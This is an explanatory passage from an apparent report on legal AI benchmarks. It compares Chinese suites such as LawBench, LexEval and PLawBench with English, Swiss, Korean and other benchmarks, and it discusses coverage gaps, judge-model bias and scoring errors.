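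A judge that is wrong in 16 per cent of cases can still compare models fairly well if its errors are random. With no ties, a true win rate of 79 per cent would appear as about 70 per cent, because random errors move the result towards 50 per cent. Systematic errors are more serious, and an agreement rate of 84 per cent does not show whether the errors are random or systematic.

A judge model may systematically favour its own writing. In *LegalOne*, Qwen3-235B graded the answers to LexEval's writing tasks, including its own. It gave itself the highest mark, 73.50 against GPT-5's 72.88, although GPT-5 was about three points ahead on the 19 multiple-choice tasks. Qwen3-Max, from the same company, got the lowest mark of the seven newer models, so the judge did not favour its company's models in general.

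In *Legal-R1*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview was both the judge and the top model. Its lead over GPT-5.4-Mini was larger under its own marking than under conventional scoring on LexEval (13.6 points against 11.3), but smaller on LawBench (5.9 against 7.6). Neither difference proves favouritism. The developers could have tested for it by having a model from another company grade the same answers, and lawyers grade those on which the two models disagreed.

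## Which areas of law and kinds of legal work are barely tested?

The four suites contain about 38,600 questions in total, but a high score is evidence only about similar work. A model could do well on all of them without ever reviewing a contract, applying a city's rules or searching a database. The table shows what each suite covers, first by area of law and then by kind of work. "Exam" means that an area appears mainly in questions from professional examinations, which also cover many other subjects.

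| Area of law or kind of work | LawBench | LexEval | LAiW | DISC-Law-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 8 of 20 tasks | At least 3 of 23 tasks | 4 of 14 tasks | Exam |
| Family, loan and labour disputes | 2 tasks | In mixed tasks | At least 3 tasks | Exam |
| Administrative law | Exam | Exam | Exam | Exam |
| Company, tax and patent law | Exam, some scenarios | Exam | Exam | 711 exam questions |
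| Court procedure | Exam | Exam | Exam | Exam |
| Local rules | None | None | None | None |
| Changes in the law over time | None | 300 questions | None | None |
| Predicting charges, sentences or judgments | 3 tasks | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | None |
| Writing a court's reasoning | None | 1 task | 1 task | None |
| Advising a client in one reply | 1 task | None | 1 task | Some of 300 open questions |
| Reviewing or drafting contracts | None | None | None | None |
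| Searching a collection of cases | None | None | None | None |
| Conversation over several turns | None | None | None | None |
| Work with search tools | None | None | None | None |

LexEval and LAiW have tasks on similar cases, but the model only chooses among four or two cases given in the prompt and never has to find one itself.

### The weight of criminal cases

Criminal law takes up so much of these benchmarks largely because the data were easy to get. The 2018 CAIL contest released more than 2.6 million criminal cases, according to *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each case records the facts, the article, the charge and the sentence, so researchers can turn it into several questions with little extra work. LawBench draws four tasks from this collection, a fifth of its total. LexEval draws three, with 1,000 questions each, which make up most of the 4,400 questions on its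 logic inference level. That level therefore mainly tests the prediction of criminal judgments. LAiW's charge questions cover only three crimes.

LawBench's 500 entity questions are narrower still, since they cover ten types of entity, such as suspect and victim, and all come from theft cases. A model that can find the stolen goods in a judgment may not be able to find the notice period in a lease. The recitation task covers 152 laws, but Fei and colleagues selected them from those that fall under just five core laws, then added some recent amendments.

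This concentration can hide differences between models. In LawBench's 2024 results, GPT-4 averaged 69.6 on the eight criminal tasks and Qwen-1.5-72B averaged 69.4. Qwen's overall lead came entirely from the other twelve tasks, where it averaged about 47 and GPT-4 about 41.

Published judgments also give the model the facts as the court found them. A lawyer has to work out the facts from a client's story, documents and the other side's denials, before any court has ruled on them.

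### Subjects that appear only in examinations

None of the four suites has a separate task or score for administrative law, which governs disputes between citizens and public authorities, or for tax law or court procedure. A reader could sort the examination questions by subject, but the groups would be small. If 100 of LawBench's 1,000 examination questions concerned administrative law, a score near 50 per cent on them would have a standard error of five percentage points.

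DISC-Law-Eval has the most questions on commercial subjects, with 394 from the patent agents' examination and 317 from the accountants'. GPT-3.5 got 91 of the patent questions right, while blind guessing would get about 55.

Hu and colleagues say lawyers already use models to review contracts, analyse evidence and do research. In LexEval, Li and colleagues list contracts among the texts a model should be able to draft, but none of their four writing tasks involves one.

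Some of the omissions are due to document length. LawBench left out case retrieval because the documents were longer than most models of 2023 could accept, and its summarization task uses only news reports of fewer than 400 words. Current models accept far longer texts, but LawBench still has no case retrieval task.

### Which version of the law applies?

Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events took place. A dispute over a contract broken in 2018 generally falls under the old Contract Law, because the Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021. A lawyer therefore needs to know both current law and the law it replaced.

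LexEval's legal evolution task was an early attempt to test how models handle changes in the law. Its 300 questions, about 2 per cent of the suite, test whether a model knows that a rule has changed, but not whether it can decide which version governs a particular case.

CLaw comes closer, because Xu and colleagues attach a version date to every provision. They began with 453 texts from the national database and kept only the 306 national statutes, leaving out texts such as the regulations of the State Council, China's central government. The dataset has only 118 more versions than laws, so at least 188 laws appear in a single version, and for those the date in the question makes no difference.

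The models' ranking depends on how exact a citation the test requires. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best at citing articles, but DeepSeek-R1 was nearly five points ahead of it on paragraphs and subparagraphs. A buyer who compared the two models only on articles would pick the one that is worse at the more exact citations Chinese judgments often need.

Xu and colleagues also tried the search functions on the Doubao and DeepSeek websites. In one example, they asked for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as it stood on 27 June 2017, four days before an amendment took effect. The correct text is one sentence giving prosecutors the right to supervise administrative litigation. Doubao correctly identified the 2014 version as the one that applied, but it returned a long list of official acts that citizens can challenge in court. That list was Article 11 in the 1989 version and became Article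 12 in 2014. Xu and colleagues' explanation of the example also numbers the articles inconsistently.

Some developers now train models to be more consistent about dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) does this for a Chinese law search model, using reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model's instructions state the current date and forbid it to use anything it has not found through search.

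### Explaining a result that the model already knows

The models ranked differently on CLaw's other part, the Guiding Cases, than on recall. Gemini-2.5-Pro came first with 84.77 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 83.30, DeepSeek-V3 with 80.11 and GPT-4.1 with 78.48. Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best at naming articles, came seventh of ten with 71.52, and OpenAI's o1 came last with 54.87. Nearly all the models got high marks for structure and clarity, so most of the differences in score came from rigour of reasoning and legal accuracy.

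Xu and colleagues conclude that legal reasoning needs both exact knowledge and general reasoning ability. They report a correlation of 0.61 between models' accuracy on articles and their ratings on the cases. With only ten models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 0.90, so the evidence for the link is weak. Their conclusion is still plausible, and Doubao's results fit it.

The printed example of a case prompt has a more serious weakness, because it includes the court's decision. The case concerns a cargo of palm oil that a shipowner diverted during a dispute over unpaid hire. The model reads that the Supreme People's Court upheld an order for the insurer to pay, and must answer whether the policy's "all risks" clause covers the loss. It can infer the answer from the result. If the other prompts follow this pattern, the test measures how well a model justifies a known outcome.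 That skill is useful to a clerk drafting a judgment after the judges have decided, but a lawyer advising a client before trial needs to predict the outcome.

### How lawyers do on the same questions

*LexGenius* has 8,385 single-answer multiple-choice questions on civil, commercial, criminal, administrative and constitutional matters. They test twenty abilities, grouped into eleven tasks and seven dimensions. The questions come from recent examinations and court cases. A language model rewrote questions that had several right answers and wrote many of the questions on ethics and society. Two students with legal training then rated each question independently, and a third settled large differences.

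The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six legal professionals who set the baseline and for three of the twelve models.

| Dimension | Professionals | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal understanding | 89.14 | 67.35 | 61.41 | 49.77 |
| Legal reasoning | 89.14 | 61.18 | 57.42 | 43.26 |
| Legal application | 89.14 | 45.91 | 45.26 | 36.99 |
| Legal ethics | 85.19 | 70.80 | 64.00 | 62.20 |
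| Legal language | 87.78 | 71.10 | 66.08 | 57.51 |
| Law and society | 87.41 | 72.40 | 66.07 | 65.47 |
| Judicial practice | 86.67 | 62.40 | 57.55 | 52.25 |
| Average | 87.78 | 64.45 | 59.68 | 52.49 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average of the twelve models. The gap between the models and the professionals was widest on questions that combined laws from several fields, where the best model got 37.9 per cent right and the professionals got 88.9 per cent. On the details of court procedure, which the older suites hardly test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.4 and the professionals scored 87.4.

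The human scores for the twenty abilities are all multiples of 1/135, which suggests that the professionals gave about 135 answers for each ability, while the models faced up to 500 questions. Each human score is therefore uncertain by several points, but a gap of 20 or more is far too large to be due to chance. The strongest models in the comparison were DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, so it doesn't show how today's best models compare with lawyers.

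Two of LexGenius's other findings deserve less trust. LexGenius reports that step-by-step reasoning barely helped, but its prompt told the models both to think step by step and to reply with a single letter. It also reports that retrieval lowered the scores of two models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 58.45 to 52.22, but the models searched a collection of other LexGenius questions instead of statutes. In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 27.86 without any help, barely above guessing, although it had scored 55.93 in the main results.

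### Clients who leave things out

PLawBench closes some of the most important gaps. Shi and colleagues wrote its 850 questions from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. The questions span 13 practical scenarios, and their subjects include corporate governance, intellectual property, labour, cross-border matters and environmental safety. The 39 legal experts who prepared the material spent an average of three hours on each question and wrote about 12,500 rubric items for a model judge to use.

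Sixty test questions are consultations in which the client's account is vague, emotional or misleading. A client may claim to be a victim of fraud when the facts do not meet the legal definition, or may leave out the fact that decides the case. The model must reply with questions for the client. A question about a decisive fact, such as whether the client's signature is on a loan agreement, earns three points, and less important questions earn two or one. Harmful suggestions lose points, and advice on forging evidence loses all of them.

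Another 750 questions test case analysis, with separate marks for the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. Some reasoning steps earn marks only if they come in the right order. In a copyright dispute over an image, for example, the model must establish that the law protects the image before it discusses infringement. Leading models scored six to eight points lower on reasoning when the order mattered.

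In the last 40 questions, the model must write a statement of claim or a defence from a disorganised story that may contain unreasonable demands. The table shows the percentage of available points that seven of the 24 models earned.

| Model | Overall | Consultation | Case analysis | Statutes in case analysis | Statements of claim | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.67 | 79.57 | 66.37 | 48.59 | 58.25 | 63.42 |
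| GPT-5 | 67.76 | 78.71 | 62.92 | 34.18 | 61.05 | 76.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.47 | 68.92 | 68.00 | 53.61 | 56.54 | 68.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.35 | 70.17 | 64.95 | 46.42 | 63.84 | 68.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.75 | 75.76 | 67.17 | 45.10 | 49.33 | 57.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 63.23 | 72.09 | 64.11 | 44.19 | 46.13 | 65.61 |
| GPT-4o | 35.76 | 47.86 | 41.66 | 15.82 | 17.81 | 17.92 |

Citing statutes was the weakest part of case analysis for every model. Shi and colleagues single out the GPT models for citing repealed law, but their table lists this error for five of the six models they examined, all except DeepSeek-V3.2, and does not show how often it happened. In drafting, models often blindly followed the client's wishes, for instance by preparing a lawsuit for someone who had no right to sue. This may be why most of them did worse on claims than on defences.

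GPT-5.2's first place is doubtful. The paper gives its drafting average as 68.58, but the two drafting scores in the table average 60.84. One of the printed figures must be wrong, and a reader cannot tell which. The overall score weights consultation, case analysis and drafting 2:5:3, so with a drafting average of 60.84, GPT-5.2's overall score would fall to 67.35, just below GPT-5's.

Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as the judge after three legal experts had marked at least a tenth of the questions in each area. The correlation between Gemini's marks and the experts' was 0.86 for consultation, 0.81 for case analysis and 0.72 for drafting. GPT-5.1 did about as well on case analysis and drafting but reached only 0.47 on consultation, so a judge that suits one kind of legal work may not suit another. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen3-Max ranked only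 sixth.

Anyone who repeats the test may get different scores. The version of *PLawBench* in the EvalScope testing toolkit has only 280 questions, including 18 consultations and 12 drafting exercises. EvalScope also reports that the official grading script awarded no points for the conclusion of a case analysis, an error its own version corrects.

### Conversations, searches and whole cases

The client in a PLawBench consultation never answers the model's questions, so the test cannot show whether the model would use the answers well. In *DLawBench*, a model plays the client and answers questions. Each of the 461 Chinese and American cases has twelve facts in two versions, one as the client believes it and one as the court found it. The model playing the client sees only the client's version, and the model under test has to uncover the differences by asking. The Chinese cases include administrative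 ones. *LexPilot* (2026) also tests how actively models question laypeople, in Chinese civil cases.

Some newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and can use tools. *LexAgentHallu* gives three agent designs the same tools for searching statutes and similar cases, looking up the exact text of an article, and checking that a charge matches the article cited. The benchmark's judge sees the same tool descriptions as the agent, so it can tell when the agent has misused a tool. It can therefore distinguish an agent that never checked a citation from one that checked it but misread the result. The case search covers only civil and criminal judgments.

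*AppellateGen* (2026) tests how well models write appeal judgments, in which a court reviews another court's decision. Its search system found 76.2 per cent of the applicable provisions within its first ten results, while a standard keyword search found 27.7 per cent. Keyword search did far better in the tests of Legal-R1, probably because many of those questions shared the wording of the provisions. The appeal cases are probably the better guide to real disputes.

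Searching also takes time and money, which none of the four older suites measures. *Legal-R1* records how many searches a model makes, how long it takes and how much text it processes.

Case retrieval, which LawBench left out, has its own benchmarks. LeCaRDv2, for example, measures how many of the relevant cases a system finds among 55,192 Chinese criminal judgments. If the relevant cases nearly always share a charge with the case in the query, a system could score well by matching charges and ignoring the details that make two thefts alike. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) audits several benchmarks for the influence of the charge.

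*LegalWorld* (2026) links the stages of a civil dispute, from consultation through drafting to trial, and reports scores for eight capabilities. A mistake in the consultation could therefore affect the later stages, unlike in LAiW, where every task uses different cases. Some LegalWorld items have an exact answer and are scored 0 or 1, while a model judge marks the others from 0 to 10. If one capability combines both kinds of item, a lenient judge could raise its score without any improvement in the model's work.

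### Long files, contracts and local rules

The newer benchmarks still use short texts. PLawBench's longest prompts, those for drafting, average 2,574 characters, compared with 4,502 for LexEval's similar-case questions. A real commercial dispute can fill several boxes with emails, invoices and witness statements, and much of a lawyer's work is finding the few pages that matter. LexGenius also notes that its questions contain no scanned contracts, photographs or recordings, which are common forms of evidence.

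Contracts have received some attention. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 legal documents on subjects such as market regulation and contract management, and 2,475 questions with references to the exact clauses that answer them. Unlike the older suites, it tests whether a system finds the right clause and uses it. But each question indicates what to look for, whereas someone reviewing a contract has to notice without a prompt that a clause is dangerous or that a necessary one is missing.

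Local rules are the clearest gap. Xu and colleagues excluded them from CLaw, along with the rules of government departments, and none of the other benchmarks described here has a task devoted to them. Many everyday questions depend on local rules. Provinces set their own minimum wages, for example, so a model that could recite all 306 national statutes might still be unable to tell a worker whether her employer was paying her the minimum wage.

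## Are Chinese legal benchmarks more developed than those in English and other languages?

Chinese legal benchmarks are more developed than others in data and criminal judgments, but not in many other respects. China has more public legal benchmarks than any other single country, and its shared collections of court data are among the largest anywhere. English-language benchmarks are stronger on contracts and long files, and testing companies run new models on them more often. China also has no clear lead in using questions written by lawyers or tasks that resemble real work.

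### How many benchmarks there are

Hu and colleagues' survey lists 58 benchmarks, which the table counts by kind and language. The English column counts only those entirely in English.

| Kind of benchmark | Chinese | English | Other or several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Finding or matching cases | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Answering questions | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ethics and robustness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
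| Classifying documents | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reasoning and predicting judgments | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Summarizing | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Extracting names and events | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 19 | 24 | 15 |

In the survey, 19 benchmarks come from China and 13 from the United States. More benchmarks are in English than in Chinese, however, because Britain, India and the European courts also supply English texts. The Chinese benchmarks concentrate on matching cases and predicting judgments, while the survey's four single-task benchmarks on contracts are all in English.

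The count has some errors. The tables by Hu's team leave out DISC-Law-Eval, although most of the team work in China and probably know the Chinese tests best. The tables also seem to list one set of 85,000 Swiss judgments twice. The general picture still agrees with *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which says that the data in international legal benchmarks come mainly from China and the United States.

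The number of questions is a poor guide to quality. The four Chinese suites have about 38,600 questions in total. LegalBench, the best-known American benchmark, has about 91,200, and LexGLUE, which combines seven older English datasets, has about 235,000. Researchers built collections like LexGLUE for programs that learn a task from thousands of labelled examples, so much of their material is training data. As Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) explain in *LegalBench*, a large language model needs only a few examples in the prompt, so researchers can put their effort into more tasks.

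### Why China has so much legal test data

The yearly CAIL contests supplied much of the data for Chinese legal benchmarks. The 2018 contest released 2.6 million criminal cases for programs that predicted the applicable law article, the charge and the prison term. The contests from 2019 to 2022 added material for tasks such as reading comprehension, summarization and proofreading, which LawBench and LexEval reuse. By 2024 the contest had a legal consultation track. Hu and colleagues report that language models helped score the coherence and relevance of the dialogue and the accuracy of its legal content. Later teams could easily turn each contest's dataset into benchmark tasks. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) counts the 2019 contest data and LeCaRD, a collection of similar criminal cases, among the largest datasets from any one jurisdiction.

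Most of the court data comes originally from China Judgments Online, a public website where courts post their decisions. *Legal Evalutions and Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) collected civil, criminal and administrative cases from it, each with the disputed issues, the court's reading of the law and the reasons for the result. But online publication cannot be the whole explanation, because American judgments are online too. The same paper took 13 American cases from CourtListener, a free database, and *DLawBench* takes 264 Chinese-law cases from China Judgments Online and 197 American cases from CourtListener.

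The form of the judgments matters at least as much. Chinese criminal courts name the article, the charge and the sentence in their judgments, and the articles come from a known list, so the courts have in effect already labelled the data. American law can also be turned into classification tasks, and 112 of LegalBench's 162 tasks are yes-or-no questions, but lawyers had to do much of the labelling. Guha and colleagues describe the cost of legal annotation as a long-standing obstacle for anyone without ready-made labels.

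The number of judgments Chinese courts publish online each year fell steeply after 2020, and at the end of 2023 the Supreme People's Court was preparing a separate database for use inside the courts. The collections from 2018 and 2019 remain available but predate the Civil Code of 2021. Researchers who want to test models on newer law will find fewer cases, and those that courts still choose to publish may not be typical.

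China also has a single national examination for legal professionals, a source of benchmark questions that many countries lack. JEC-QA contains 26,365 questions from it, though Fan and colleagues list 21,072, probably because they counted only one part of the dataset. They also list 1,195 questions from the Multistate Bar Exam, the multiple-choice test that most American states share, and 2,130 from Brazilian bar examinations.

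Developers of 2023's legal-specific models also needed to show that further training on legal text had helped, and DISC-Law-Eval began as a test for this purpose.

### What lawyers contributed to LegalBench

Guha and colleagues published a call for tasks in August 2022 and checked the submissions for legal correctness. Lawyers, legal scholars and computer scientists contributed, and the paper has 40 authors. Some tasks adapt existing datasets, some use material that legal scholars had labelled by hand for earlier research but never released, and others are new. The tasks draw on 36 sources.

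The tasks cover six kinds of reasoning. A model may have to spot the legal issue in a post on an advice forum, recall a rule, apply it, reach the conclusion, interpret a text, or identify the function of a passage of legal argument. In one task, the model reads that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods and the common law governs contracts for services and land, and must then decide which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike for 50 dollars.

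For some tasks, evaluators also grade the explanation, using an answer guide that lists the inferences it needs. A reply that only restates the rule and gives the right result counts as correct but contains no analysis. To include analysis, it must also make the inference, for example that a bike is a movable thing and therefore a good. None of the four Chinese suites grades correctness and analysis separately in this way.

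The count of 162 tasks overstates how much of the law LegalBench covers. Three contract datasets supply 86 of the tasks, and in 38 of these the model decides whether a clause is of one particular type, such as a clause that lets one party audit the other's books. LawBench puts its 20 labels for marital disputes into a single task, which would be 20 tasks if counted LegalBench's way.

LegalBench shares some of the Chinese suites' gaps. Its first edition has no long documents, because most models of the time accepted only a few pages. It includes only questions with an objectively correct answer, and each task tests one step of an analysis, so an early mistake never affects a later step. Only five of its 162 tasks test whether a model can recall legal rules. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that it is entirely in English and weighted towards American law and contracts. Hu and colleagues add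 that its framework of issue, rule, application and conclusion fits common law more naturally than civil law.

Strong models now do so well on LegalBench that it hardly separates them. On 1 October 2026, the *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* from Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56 per cent and GLM 5.3 27th with 84.84. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.02, so more than a year of progress added only about two and a half points.

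Even so, LegalBench is better maintained than its Chinese counterparts. Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard compares 149 models under one procedure, while LAiW's leaderboard has added no models since January 2024. Researchers still use LawBench and LexEval, but they mostly run the tests themselves. As a result, two papers published LexEval scores 42 points apart for the same model.

### Harder questions from Zurich

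LEXam, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is built from 340 law examinations held in 116 courses at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. It has 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, in English and German, on Swiss, European and international law. Professors wrote the questions and the reference answers, which average 248 words. A panel of three language models grades answers to the open questions by comparing them with the professors' answers.

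The multiple-choice part has 4,696 questions, but the team generated them all from only 761 original ones. A question might contain five statements about a case, and each option lists a different combination of them as true. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the team could offer 4, 8, 16 or 32 options for the same question. The table shows how the number of options changed the scores on 385 questions.

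| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

With all 32 options, the model has to judge all five statements correctly. Gemini's score of 35.6 per cent is roughly what it would get if it judged each statement correctly 81 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, since 0.81⁵ is about 0.35. With only four options, a model can often rule out the wrong combinations without being sure of every statement. Most multiple-choice questions in the Chinese suites have four options, so they probably overstate the models' ability in the same way.

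Newer models still get many of these questions wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5 per cent on the version with 16 options, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4. On the open questions, GPT-5 led with 70.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-235B scored 47.3. In the tests of newer models on LexEval, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B were only about three points apart on the multiple-choice tasks. LEXam may be better at detecting differences between models, but Qwen3 may also know less about Swiss law than about Chinese law, and these two results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

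### Whole client files

English benchmarks lead most clearly in tests that resemble a lawyer's daily work. In May 2026 the legal software company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), with about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe a task in which a partner briefly instructs the agent to review the files for a $458 million takeover. The files contain eight material contracts and other documents that may be irrelevant. The agent has to find the clauses that take effect when a company changes owner, assess the risk and write a memorandum for the board.

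A model judge then checks the memorandum against 57 criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80 per cent useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal. Some Chinese benchmarks also test models with tools, including LegalAgentBench, which has 300 tasks and 37 tools. PLawBench also uses expert rubrics, but it gives credit for each point earned.

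The strict rule lowers scores sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, found that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6 per cent of the individual criteria but fully passed only 14.2 per cent of the tasks, and that 13 of 28 models passed none. With about 60 criteria per task, Claude Fable 5 would have passed fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks if its failures were independent of one another. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, which is better for a law firm than the same number of errors spread evenly over all its work.

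Progress has been fast. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* reported a top score of 7.1 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.7. By 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.08 per cent and two other models tied at 25.00 per cent. These figures come from different versions of the benchmark, so they show only roughly how much the models have improved. The last two scores match 13/48 and 12/48, which suggests a set of 48 tasks or a small multiple of it. With 48 tasks, first and second place would be one task apart.

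Harvey sells the kind of agent that LAB tests, which gives it an interest in what the benchmark counts as legal work. Harvey averaged scores from several companies' models to limit the graders' bias, and outside companies have since run their own versions. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that only part of the dataset is public. Keeping some tasks private protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria.

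Other recent English tests cover advice for the public. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* has 262 expert-written questions on American immigration law, and the best model scored 75.44 per cent in October 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes an American test of 23 models on civil legal problems. The models met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria for directing people to local services, though they explained the law better. The Chinese benchmarks do not test whether models can direct people to local help.

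### Civil law benchmarks outside China

Fei and colleagues overlooked that South Korea and Switzerland have civil law, and both countries had large benchmarks before LawBench appeared. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes LBOX OPEN (2022), which has about 50,000 items from Korean court decisions for sorting cases, summarizing them and predicting judgments. SCALE, the Swiss benchmark, has about 850,000 items in five languages from federal and cantonal courts. LEXTREME (2023) combines 11 existing datasets in many languages, with about a million items.

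Japan, another civil law country, has held a yearly contest, COLIEE, for longer than China has. COLIEE uses Japanese bar examination questions and Civil Code articles as well as judgments of the Federal Court of Canada, so it covers both civil and common law (*Computational Law*, 2025).

Only 24 of the 58 benchmarks in Hu's survey are entirely in English, and three of those concern European Union law or the European Court of Human Rights. Yet *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test for Taiwan, still says that most benchmarks rely on material from common law and English-speaking jurisdictions. Taiwan's lack of a large benchmark of its own was a better reason to build one.

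### Tests written for local law

Most of the newer benchmarks in other languages use local law instead of translations. Several take their material from courts and legislation:

- Korea: *KoBLEX* (2025) has questions that require several provisions at once. Models search a collection of 608 statutes, divided into about 233,500 paragraphs, and receive separate marks for the provisions they find and for the answer. KoLegalQA, which experts checked, is for advice to the public, and *TriBench-Ko* (2026) examines the risks of using models in court work.
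- Taiwan: *TW-LegalBench* has 14,325 criminal judgments covering 107 kinds of crime. Its makers also labelled every examination question with the statute it concerns, 43 in all, so they can report scores for separate areas of law. The four mainland suites cannot do this without extra work.
- Saudi Arabia: *ALARB* (2025) contains more than 13,000 cases from the commercial courts, in the original Arabic, together with the statutes that govern them.
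- Brazil: *LegalBench-BR* (2026) has models sort state appeal decisions into five areas of law, with equal numbers from each. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore score 20 per cent, not the 65 or so that such a model earned on LAiW's civil task. Claude and GPT models did tend to put doubtful cases under civil law.
- India: IL-TUR has eight tasks on Indian legal documents, and some of them cover nine Indian languages.
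- Thailand: *NitiBench+* (2026) covers 17 domains of Thai law and takes account of changes over time.

Other benchmarks rely on examinations. Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *JBE-QA*, turned ten years of the Japanese bar examination into 3,464 true-or-false statements on the Constitution, the Civil Code and the Penal Code. These are easy to mark but differ from the real examination questions, so *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) keeps the original format. In *LegalBench.PT*, a benchmark for Portugal, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to convert real examination questions into multiple-choice and similar formats. A legal professional checked only a sample, and Portuguese lawyers answered some of the questions to provide a baseline. According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), OAB-Bench keeps 105 writing tasks from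 the Brazilian bar examination and the instructions that human markers use.

Language models can look much better in examination results than in lawyers' assessments. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* that leading models regularly passed India's multiple-choice law examinations and often matched recent top scorers. Lawyers also blind-marked long answers to the examination for advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court, and no model beat the best human candidate. They criticised the models' handling of procedure, their citations and their failure to write in a style that suited the court.

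Some smaller projects test reliability more directly than the four Chinese suites do. In German law, *BenGER* (2026) combines published examination cases with new cases and 531 short questions that its legal experts wrote. The new material was previously unpublished, so the models tested are very unlikely to have seen it in training. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) has models name the article that governs a question about data protection in Saudi Arabia or the European Union. It records honest refusals separately from wrong articles, article numbers that do not exist and repealed provisions. LawBench's abstention rate does not make most of these distinctions.

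Spanish-speaking Latin America had few legal benchmarks until recently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) cites a review that found no dedicated Spanish-language legal benchmark for the region, and it introduces 1,042 expert-checked questions on ten areas of Colombian law. The models' answers were nearly always relevant to the question but often wrong. Such errors are dangerous because 40 per cent of the judges, lawyers and other court workers in a 2023 UNESCO survey had already used such tools for work.

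African law has the largest gap. None of the 58 benchmarks in Hu's survey is specific to an African country. Limited access to legal texts is probably part of the reason. Laws.Africa's *Open Access to African Legal Information* reports that over 90 per cent of the African countries it surveyed do not provide the essentials of free access to statutes, judgments and official gazettes. A team in one of those countries would have to collect the law before writing questions about it, whereas a team in China in 2018 could download millions of labelled cases.

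### Why translation does not fill the gap

Translating an existing benchmark takes far less work than writing a new one, and researchers routinely do it for mathematics, where the answers are the same in every language. Answers to legal questions depend on the country, so a translated legal benchmark would still test the law of the country it was written for.

LegalBench's question about Alice's bike would still be about American law if it were translated into German, because German law has no division between the Uniform Commercial Code and the common law. A good score on the translation would show that a model can read German, but not that it could help anyone in Germany. LexEval's question about the age of criminal responsibility makes sense everywhere, but its answer key is right only for China.

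Legal terms also lose their meaning in translation. The Chinese Criminal Code has a short custodial sentence that English versions usually call "detention", which many readers would take to mean being held before trial. LexEval's prison terms of up to 80 "years" are probably a translation error. Fan and colleagues used separate English and German examinations for LEXam because they feared such shifts in meaning, but this makes results harder to compare across languages. Models did better on the English questions, but the German ones also contain more Swiss law, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to language.

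The language of a question can change which law a model applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models infer the user's country partly from the language and can get it wrong while giving a fluent and plausible answer. A model may therefore answer a translated question that names no country under a different law from the one in the answer key. Questions in their original language can have the same problem, because Taiwan and mainland China share a written language but have different civil codes, as do Portugal and Brazil.

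These differences also make it unsafe to compare scores across countries. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025), which tests legal search systems, argues that some legal systems differ too fundamentally for such comparisons. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023), the paper on the Swiss benchmark SCALE, warns that results for one country could mislead when applied to another. A score of 60 on LawBench and 86 on LegalBench would not show that a model knows American law better than Chinese law. *DLawBench* is a better basis for comparison because it tests Chinese and American cases in the same way, using four kinds of client, from cooperative to hostile, although the cases may still differ in difficulty.

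Translated benchmark questions work best when the prompt contains all the text the model has to interpret. *ArabLegalEval* (2024) has more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Saudi legal documents, and adds a translated part of LegalBench on consumer contracts and privacy policies. A model can decide whether a company may share a customer's data by reading the policy, whatever language it is in. Only the Saudi questions can test whether the model knows if the policy is lawful in Saudi Arabia.
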